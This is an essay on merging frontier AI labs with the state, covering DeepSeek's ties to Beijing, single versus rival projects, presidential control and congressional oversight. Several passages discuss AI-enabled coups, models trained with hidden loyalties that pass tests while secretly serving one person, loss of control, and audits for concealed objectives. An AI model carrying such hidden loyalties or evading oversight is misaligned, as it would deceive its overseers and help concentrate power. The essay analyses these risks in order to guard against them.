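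In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report with an annex on Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Repeated visits are better evidence of a relationship than a tender that names a downloadable model, but what the visitors discussed is not public, and the visits could have been anything from sales meetings to joint work on an attack.

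The essay's "no evidence" is therefore too strong, and was when it appeared in June 2026. It is more defensible to say that nobody has publicly proved deep involvement by a leading Chinese lab. American labs have closer military ties on the public record, with signed Pentagon contracts and Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency, but that record is also much fuller for them. DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose anything. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* describes how a luggage maker's stock-exchange filing provided rare public evidence of what investors had paid for DeepSeek's shares, and military work would be much easier to hide than a funding round.

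### How each side's controls justify the other's

The Cairo Review mainly warns that each country mistakes the other's partial controls for full militarization. It reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a private lab's values override national security. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board, and American executives' comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons strengthen that impression. American analysts conclude from Beijing's steering of Chinese labs that the labs are already effectively nationalized.

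Each belief is partly right, which makes it hard to correct. Acting on it can also make it truer. In the essay, one trigger for tighter American control is evidence that China has tied its best models to its military, and one condition for tighter Chinese control is a dangerous advance by American labs. Officials in either country who want more power over their own labs can cite the other country as a reason.

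Some of this feedback would happen without any misunderstanding. American export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, which gives Beijing a reason to decide who gets them. Sudden restrictions on American models, like the one on Fable 5, make freely downloadable Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers. The House committees' report describes the spread of those Chinese models as a deliberate strategy by China to create dependence, and the committees' chairmen want wider federal restrictions on the models.

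Trade interests can interrupt the cycle. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American interagency panel approved export restrictions on DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" after the Pentagon expanded its 1260H list, but it had announced no specific retaliation when Mondaq published *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List*.

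### Ownership as a measure of merger

| Question | DeepSeek in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who owns the firm? | Mostly Liang; state-linked investors have small stakes, nearly all without votes |
| Who holds the weights? | Anyone, for published models; DeepSeek, for the rest |
| Who has release authority? | Regulators, for public services in China; so far DeepSeek, for downloads |
| Who sets permitted uses? | Regulators, for the Chinese chatbot; almost nobody, for published weights |
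| Who allocates compute? | DeepSeek, within official guidance on foreign chips |
| Who clears or appoints key staff? | Liang appoints them; some reportedly need approval to travel |

DeepSeek would probably fail the exit test if the security services made a serious demand. No Chinese lab has openly refused such a demand, so the best evidence is a milder act of defiance. In October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days, they halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by his payments company, Ant. A lab founder who remembers this may do what the government wants without being ordered to.

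But DeepSeek also set its own terms for investors, including state-owned ones, and went back to Nvidia's chips when Huawei's failed in training. DeepSeek is further into soft nationalization than any American lab, though the public evidence does not show officials directing its research.

China's government could take over its labs more easily than any American president could, but it has chosen not to. That is evidence against forecasts of hard nationalization, because it suggests that even a state with few legal obstacles sees advantages in private ownership. It is not evidence against a merger, because the state also influences labs without owning them. A forecasting question about large government shareholdings would not count the national fund's 0.3% stake in DeepSeek, and it would miss the chip guidance, registration rules and passport restrictions.

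## Whether one merged project concentrates power more than rival firms

A merger with the state need not leave only one AI project. The Chinese government steers several labs without combining them, and the US government could do the same. A Manhattan Project for AI would remove both the competition between labs, by combining them, and the separation between the companies and the government, by putting them under state control.

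### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, with substantial government involvement in both cases.

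A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would face less pressure to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect this safety benefit to be fairly small. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rival companies also have reasons to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research.

Merging the labs could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling American compute might lengthen it, and a country that is far ahead can pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work matters most, without losing its lead. But China might centralise too, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the US chip supply, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

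The effect on security is similarly unclear. A single project would give spies fewer systems to break into and would get more government help defending them, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them. They believe the government could secure several labs if it chose to. A sceptic can reply that a thief needs to break into only the least protected lab near the frontier.

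They are more confident that centralising would concentrate power. With no competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. The project would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than they would under competition. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several labs. Checks and balances could help, but a powerful project could later abandon them, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling to survive.

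Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because of this concentration, but stress that they are very uncertain. They think how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. They also doubt that centralisation is inevitable, partly because a government can get deeply involved through contracts and partnerships instead.

### Loss of control and bad management

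Their conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and concede that a higher risk could outweigh their worry about concentrated power. Someone who put the chance at 50% would care much less about which people were in charge.

More projects could also mean more chances of failure. If three independent projects each had a 3% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. This overstates the difference, because labs use similar methods and could share the same flaws. A single project with everyone's compute might also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, before researchers had learned to control them. But if one failure would be catastrophic, the added risk from having more projects is a serious argument for centralising, and Hadshar and Davidson give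 it little attention.

The argument assumes that the single project would be at least as careful as the average lab. Companies did most of the work in earlier state projects such as Hanford, so the researchers would probably be competent. The greater worry is the judgement of officials who could overrule them. The order that took Fable 5 offline, for example, came with 90 minutes' notice and no published standard. A single project depends entirely on one set of managers, but with several labs it is more likely that at least one is reckless. Which risk is worse depends on whether careful labs can limit the damage a reckless one does.

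### An illustrative model of abuse

The same question arises when the danger comes from people. Suppose the people running a single project would use its AI to seize power illegally with probability p, and that nobody could stop them. If there are k rival projects instead, suppose each attempts a seizure with the same probability p, and the others fail to stop it with probability q. Each project then has a pq chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ.

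The numbers in this example are invented. With p = 5% and three rivals, rivalry is safer than a single project only if q is below about 0.34. When p is small, the threshold is close to 1/k, where k is the number of rivals, so each additional rival must improve protection enough to offset the risk that it will abuse power itself.

| Chance that the others fail to stop an attempt (q) | Total risk with three rivals | Risk with one project |
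|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 0.34 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 8.7% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 5% |

A decisive lead raises q. Labs with similar models can detect one another's cyberattacks, repair the flaws those attacks exploit and give the government equally good tools. Rivals can't do much against a lab that is several generations ahead, especially if that lab's AI is speeding up its research. In 2026 the leading labs overtook one another within weeks, so none had such a lead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to prevent one, such as requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

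But a lead raises q only for the leader. If the leading lab would always succeed and the other two never would, the total risk is 5%, the same as for a single project. A runaway leader therefore removes the benefit of rivalry but doesn't make rivalry worse than a single project. Rivalry is worse only if several labs could each succeed, perhaps because AI makes attack much easier than defence.

The model also assumes that a single project is no more likely to attempt abuse than a private lab. If closeness to the government and the lack of outside experts raised the project's chance of attempting abuse from 5% to 10%, rivalry would be safer whenever q was below about 0.69. If strong internal checks cut that chance to 2%, the threshold would fall to about 0.13. No one can measure these probabilities, so the model is more useful for showing where people disagree than for deciding who is right.

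It leaves out collusion between labs, foreign rivals and seizures by the AI itself. It also leaves out the courts, Congress and the army, which might stop a single project. For a merger, the most important omission is the government. A government separate from the labs can stop one of them quickly, as it did with Fable 5, and a separate lab can refuse the government, as Anthropic did. If three labs all had to obey the same officials, they would offer no more protection than a single project against abuse by those officials, including a seizure of power by the president.

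### The race for a decisive lead

The usual argument for a single American project is that the US must build superintelligence before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines that argument on its own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this.

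If an American project could give the US a decisive military advantage, China or Russia would see it as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it finished. They might instead steal the research, which would end the US lead. A decisive advantage requires extremely rapid progress, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid progress also leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely and leave American democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

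They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to do whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability x, it expects 10x from restraint and 2x + (1 − x) from racing, so it should hold back if x is above 1/9. Mutual inspections could easily provide that much confidence.

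Much depends on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If American officials thought winning alone was worth more than 10, because they expected to control the system and trusted themselves with it, they would race whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship make such a high value unreasonable. That reply rests on a judgement about the size of those risks, which the game assumes.

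Their warning about power at home also applies to private labs, since they name a single company as a possible controller. It is a reason not to seek a decisive lead, and it favours domestic rivalry only if rivalry prevents one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) restates the dangers and adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. It also notes doubts about whether a decisive lead is possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly.

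### Public control and its critics

Competition between labs might prevent a seizure of power but still leave the public with no say. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, object that a few people at a few companies are deciding whether to build AGI. Some labs have invited public input into how their models behave, but the companies still set the agenda, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will want a return. Lazar and Pascal want much deeper democratic oversight and an AI "public option", a well-funded public developer working alongside the private labs.

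A merger with the national security state would not necessarily give supporters of a public option what they want. Although voters can remove a president, they would struggle to judge a classified project. A public option would also add a competitor, whereas a single merged project would remove several. Lazar and Pascal warn that even under public ownership, if AGI proves better than people at governing, officials may hand it one decision after another until elections decide very little.

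In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues against public control. He says markets discover which ideas work, but when a government owns part of an industry, officials have to pick winners and companies learn to please them. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. Thierer also fears for free speech, because a government with influence over AI models could shape what people read and learn. He quotes David Sacks's warning that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

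One of Thierer's examples weakens his emphasis on ownership. He says that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and talk-show hosts' remarks about Trump. Those broadcasters are privately owned. Competition between private labs would also do little to protect speech if officials could withhold something that every lab needed. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the labs from the left, shares Thierer's doubt that promoting national monopolies makes a country competitive.

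A weak state can threaten freedom as well. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty depends on a balance between a capable state and a society able to restrain it. Too much state power produces a "despotic Leviathan", and too little produces an "absent Leviathan". *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places the United States and Britain inside the corridor, China since 1949 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the absent extreme.

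Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a free country out of the corridor between a despotic state and an absent one, in either direction. It could give officials far better surveillance and let them automate decisions that civil servants now make with some discretion. It could also give companies and other private groups so much capability that the state loses its authority. A merger would reduce the danger from private groups by increasing the danger from the state.

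*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) helps explain why a state with its own AI workforce might be hard to restrain. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and even dictators need people to staff their security services. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that controlled enough AI labour would be in a similar position. If rival companies owned that labour instead, officials would have to bargain with the companies, but citizens would still lose much of their leverage.

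### Designs for limiting a single project

Some proposals try to reduce racing and protect the weights without giving one project so much power. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features in case the government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Leaders and technical staff could both trigger an emergency pause. Auditors and a separate risk team would monitor the project from inside, and staff could challenge decisions through a representative who kept their names secret.

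Urgent warnings would be modeled on CRITIC, the system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Another unit would prepare for foreign attacks, stolen weights and attempts to seize power within the project. The remaining features cover methods for verifying international agreements and limits on automated research.

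Most of these features guard against accidents and loss of control. The board would be the main protection against deliberate abuse, but it would work only if the people holding the model weights obeyed it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it was very powerful. A law from Congress would only partly prevent this. The auditors and the dissent channel would at least make it harder to defy the board in secret.

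Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to safety testing and pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the domestic race in pre-training and still give customers a choice of suppliers.

The project would still have the strongest models first. If it used them to automate its own research, it could pull far ahead of the companies without their knowing, so outsiders would have to check that it was sharing what it had promised. The companies could also make the models more dangerous after the project had tested them. Bullock and colleagues cite research on techniques applied after training. Most of these improved a model at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have,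 often for less than 1% of the original training cost. Safety testing would therefore have to continue at the companies. A looser alternative would keep several labs but require them to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that would divide control among governments, on the model of the satellite organisation Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

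The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company to hire, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The US could block those decisions but not pass them alone. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights and have access to kill switches for the data centres.

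Dividing the weights protects a stored copy, but a data centre has to put the parts together to run the model. Half of the data centres would be on US soil, and an American president could order troops into them. The kill switches might deter that. The proposal's author doubts that Washington would accept them, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The author also worries that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development, and has become less sure since first writing the proposal that it is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to make AI behave as intended. In the model above, the other eight governments would replace the rival companies, and q would depend on whether they could shut the system down before the US locked them out.

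## Presidential control of a merged project and the checks on it

A purely American project would have no foreign partners able to shut down its data centres, so any limits on the president would have to come from inside the United States. A merger would favour him over Congress and the courts from the start, because the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the offices that direct them all answer to him. Congress can pass laws and judges can hear lawsuits, but the people who held the weights and ran the models would take daily orders from the president.

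### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator relies on officials, police and soldiers, who can stop him by refusing an order. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within about three hours of the declaration. A general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but his soldiers did not do so. Yoon denied giving that order.

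In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson, who discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, studies how quickly AI may advance and how people might use it to take power. The paper describes three dangers:

- A leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him alone.
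- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person. If AI systems help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and gain an advantage in strategy, weapons design or cyberwarfare that nobody else could match.

A merger makes AI that is openly loyal to the president more likely, because the lab can no longer refuse to build it. The design might not look sinister, since armies expect weapons to obey the chain of command, and the president is at the top of it.

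Exclusive access would probably become a bigger problem too, though that depends on who controls releases. A merged project could extend the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order to a year, or never release its best models. Hadshar and Davidson also argue in their Forethought note that because there is only one president, the fewer projects there are, the more closely the government can tie itself to each.

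Hidden loyalties are the one danger that a merger might reduce. If a lab's chief executive planted one in a model that the army was about to buy, officials inside the lab would have a better chance of finding it than an ordinary customer would. But they would find it hard to expose a loyalty that their superiors had ordered, and secrecy rules would keep out most of the independent experts who could expose it.

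All of this concerns AI that does not exist yet. In 2026 no army could replace most of its soldiers with machines, and a leader who tried would have to trust that the AI was loyal to him. The argument may apply sooner to office work. A president who wants to do something unlawful also needs lawyers, analysts and administrators, and AI could replace many of them well before it could replace an infantry division.

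### Appropriations, briefings and inspectors general

The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress appropriates. Secrecy has weakened that check before. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told three House leaders about the atomic bomb and asked them to help fund it. Most members then voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

A merged AI project might not need Congress to fund its research. The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell, but AI labs have paying customers and private investors, who would go on funding the research if the state gained control of a lab through contracts, licences and pressure. Congress could still refuse money for purely military versions, but it settles budgets about once a year, and a lab can train a new model in less time.

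Congress also relies on secret briefings. For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the president tell only eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. He can sometimes wait until after the operation to tell them. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff. A legislator given an afternoon's briefing on a model's training, without an expert of their own present, would be in much the same position.

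Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have the staff and time that legislators lack. They can demand documents, and they report to Congress. But the defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from examining sensitive operations or intelligence matters, as long as Congress is told afterwards. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Eight months later a federal judge ruled that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

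### Judges who defer

Judges defer to the executive more on national security than on most subjects, partly because they doubt their ability to assess military risks. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence, or even to dismiss a case, because it involves state secrets. And people who cannot find out what the government has done to them may be unable to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would monitor their communications.

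A merger would also remove the most likely plaintiff. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and documents and a lot of money at stake. The managers of a merged lab would have no comparable reason to sue the government that funds them, and outsiders would know too little to sue in their place. Even a willing plaintiff might sue too late to stop officials from copying the weights.

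### Staff and rival firms

A president can discourage refusal without AI by firing people. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, says in The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* that analysts hesitate to write about controversial subjects. Himes is a Democrat with a political interest in the charge, but he says an official survey of intelligence staff also found that they felt political pressure. The administration has fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers. At least two of the analysts it fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela.

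Mass firings have had a practical drawback because someone still has to do the work. AI would reduce that drawback by doing some of it. It would also give people less time to object, and officials could not stall an order that a system drafts, approves and carries out in seconds.

Lab employees face fewer restrictions for now. According to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, dozens of OpenAI and Google researchers signed the brief that supported Anthropic in court. In a merged project, many lab employees would hold security clearances. They could still complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but they could lose their jobs for protesting publicly and face prosecution if the protest revealed classified information.

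Rival firms protect a lab's right to refuse, but they also make its refusal less effective. In February the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, said that if Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's plan, "there are other sources" (Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026)). OpenAI's agreement soon showed that he was right. Rivals are more useful for exposing one another's misconduct, but they could do this much less if they all worked under the same secrecy rules.

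### How fast the checks worked in 2025 and 2026

The disputes over AI and chip companies in these two years are a mild test of the checks, because no one tried to seize power in any of them. They do show how long each check took to work.

| Action by the executive | How quickly it took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Taking nearly 10% of Intel (August 2025) | 15 days after Trump demanded the chief executive's resignation | A shareholder sued; the government still held the shares in December 2026 |
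| Telling agencies to stop using Claude (February 2026) | Within hours at several agencies | Judge Lin suspended the order after 27 days |
| Excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work under the newer procurement law (March 2026) | Within days | The D.C. Circuit left it in force in April and upheld it in September |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 90 minutes | Negotiation ended them after about 18 days |
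| Assuring Nvidia's board about Jensen Huang (November 2026) | Huang returned 11 days after resigning | Members of both parties demanded an explanation |

Each action took effect before any outside body had reviewed it. That is normal in government, and it matters less when a court can correct mistakes later. But Trump gave the order about Claude in a social media post, and agencies obeyed it before the Pentagon had finished its paperwork. Hegseth announced his ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic in another post, though no statute authorised the ban. If officials will act on a post, the formal steps that let lawyers and watchdogs object come too late.

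The two courts split on the Anthropic case, but for a company with a good case that is still better than having no court. Of the five actions, however, a judge stopped only the order about Claude, and that took a lawsuit from an independent lab.

### The November 2026 elections

The Republican-controlled Congress did little to oversee AI. Senate Democrats began considering a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons within days of the Pentagon dispute, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), but they were in the minority. In August, the technology news site TNW counted Congress's responses to the summer's AI incidents and found letters, a briefing request and a bill with no prospects, but no hearings or subpoenas.

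Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027, when they will gain the power to compel testimony and documents. According to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), the Senate can also slow the appointment of judges, and new cabinet members will need some Democratic votes. A president can still appoint people to a White House task force without Senate approval.

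The investigators have higher priorities than AI. Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, named four targets: the Trump family's businesses, immigration enforcement, donors to the White House ballroom and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (RTTNews' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Names 4 Targets For Investigations* (2026)). The family's businesses include World Liberty Financial, so that inquiry could extend to the Emirati chip deal. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* lists Hegseth among other possible targets, and Himes plans his own inquiry into the spy agencies.

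The return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made presidential influence over technology companies a much more central question. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the reactions. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, promised an investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Garcia objected to a president taking part in the board decisions of a company he had invested in. Republican Senator John Curtis asked which officials had weighed in and what they had told the board, and three Republican committee chairmen said that Huang's return did not settle the national security questions. The tracker also notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was no longer on the witness list for a Senate hearing on 3 December.

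The White House has already begun to resist. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* reports that Garcia wrote to 12 people close to the president on 18 November. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, responded to Democrats' various requests the same day, saying the administration did not have to answer members of the minority, according to VietNamNet's *Nghị sĩ Dân chủ yêu cầu các con, đồng minh của ông*. That argument will no longer apply in January, but a subpoena can still take years to enforce. In Trump's first term, House Democrats subpoenaed his former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

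Remembering those fights, Democrats plan to get information about the administration from private companies instead, according to Semafor. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in the National Law Review reports that senior House Democrats have also asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of finding them. Both approaches depend on the labs being separate from the executive. If a merger made a lab's records government secrets, officials could refuse to hand them over, and Congress would have to fight the White House for them again.

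Legislation will be harder than oversight. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many new laws, but Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and the Democrats are well short of the votes to override him. Their best legislative option may be to refuse to renew existing laws, since the president cannot veto a refusal. Either chamber could let most of the Defense Production Act lapse, or demand limits on its use against AI labs in return for an extension. This tactic would not work on export controls, which were used to shut down Fable 5, because they have no expiry date.

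### Voters against founders

Some people will think concern about presidential control is misplaced, because voters can punish a president's party, as they did in November, but cannot punish unelected lab founders. Some of Anthropic's sympathisers partly agree. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reports that groups opposed to Hegseth's demands wrote that Americans should not have to rely on a company as "the last line of defense" for their rights, because that was Congress's job.

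MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters were judging what they could see, such as data centres, company announcements and open quarrels between labs and officials, not a classified project. Elections are also slow, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so voters can punish only his party.

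Lab founders answer to fewer people than a president does, but a separate government can stop them. No stronger body would exist to stop a president who abused a merged project. The democratic argument is therefore a good case for rules that Congress writes and courts enforce, but a much weaker one for a merger that a president carries out through contracts and orders, because most of the elected government would have had no part in that merger.

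### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks require it, and to build protections against coups into any project that goes ahead. One protection is to give several branches of government access to the best models. Congress and the inspectors general could then use AI as capable as the president's to check his budgets, legal claims and cyber operations. For security, the other branches would probably have to use the models remotely, and whoever ran the servers could cut them off. Getting access through a separate lab would reduce that risk, but this would not be possible after a complete merger.

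Auditors could also check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and there is some evidence that this can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only query the model and could not see its weights or training data. Auditors of a merged project would need access to both, which would require clearances that the executive grants and can revoke. Their task would also be harder than the experiment, because someone planning to take power would try to defeat the auditors, and Anthropic did not.

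A third proposal is to publish the rules that government models follow, including whose orders they obey and what they must refuse. Officials might object that enemies would learn the models' limits, but general rules need not reveal operations, and the Pentagon already publishes its policy on autonomous weapons. The more serious problem is that outsiders could not tell whether a secret model followed the published rules, so publication would achieve little without audits.

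*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to law into AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. These agents would refuse to act illegally even if the people they worked for ordered them to. The idea borrows from the law on human agents, which assumes that an employee keeps his own duty to obey the law (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the government should verify this behaviour before it gives agents any official power. With such agents, an army or ministry that ran on AI would regain something like the check that the South Korean soldiers' refusal provided.

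Scholars who support the idea are still cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only "plausibly desirable". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. It adds that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance law is an example. An agent that obeyed the law perfectly would still help monitor millions of Americans if the law allowed it.

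Someone also has to decide what the law is. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. An AI agent built on the same principle would refuse only orders the president had already called illegal. If the agent relied on its own reading of the law instead, an unelected model trained by a company or an agency could overrule him on a disputed question. A workable compromise might be for the agent to refuse only plainly unlawful orders and pass doubtful ones to a human lawyer outside the chain of command, though that would be slow in a war.

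The D.C. Circuit's September ruling is another obstacle, because the Pentagon might use it to exclude a lab for building law-following AI. Congress could rule out refusals of unlawful orders as grounds for exclusion. The annual defence bill would be the natural place to do this, because it is harder for a president to veto than a separate AI law.

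## Whether officials or lab leaders would control a merged project

The proposed safeguards against presidential abuse assume that the president, or someone who answers to him, really directs the merged project. A merger does not guarantee that. A lab that cannot refuse an order still has a great deal of influence if officials only ever order what its managers suggest. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which often goes to whoever has the information. A merger gives the state formal authority over a lab, but real authority could go three ways:

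- Officials direct the lab. They decide what it trains and who may use the result, and the managers carry out those decisions. G42 works this way, because the same man runs the company and national security.
- The lab directs officials. They sign the orders, but they depend on the lab's staff to tell them what is possible, dangerous or urgent. Something like this happened to the telephone network in 1918, when AT&T's president became the postmaster general's confidential adviser.
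- A small joint group escapes both institutions. A few officials and executives run the project together, and neither the rest of the government nor the lab's board can find out what they are doing or stop them. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* could turn into such a group.

### What each side can do without the other

The side that can more easily walk away from a bargain usually gets better terms. The state can legally issue orders and withhold licences, and it could send soldiers or police to occupy a data centre. It can classify a project and prosecute anyone who talks about it. It also grants permits for power lines and exports, and funds contracts. Nearly all of these powers are better for stopping a lab than for getting good research out of it.

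The lab has the staff, the weights and a lot of unwritten know-how. If its engineers left, officials with a copy of the weights could keep running the current model but would struggle to build the next one.

A lab can also use its own models before the government can. Trump's June order gives the government an early look at a powerful model, but the lab's staff may already have been using it for months. In its filing for the November share sale, Anthropic said its models "increasingly perform our research", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If such a model is also good at law and negotiation, the lab can use it to prepare for talks with officials who have nothing comparable.

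### A contract worth 1.4% of revenue

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. In February 2026, when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in one year, the money would have been about 1.4% of that revenue. The real share was probably much smaller, since the Pentagon had committed little of OpenAI's equally large award.

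The contract has since become even less important. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $200 million would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue. Officials could not have expected the loss of the contract to change the company's mind.

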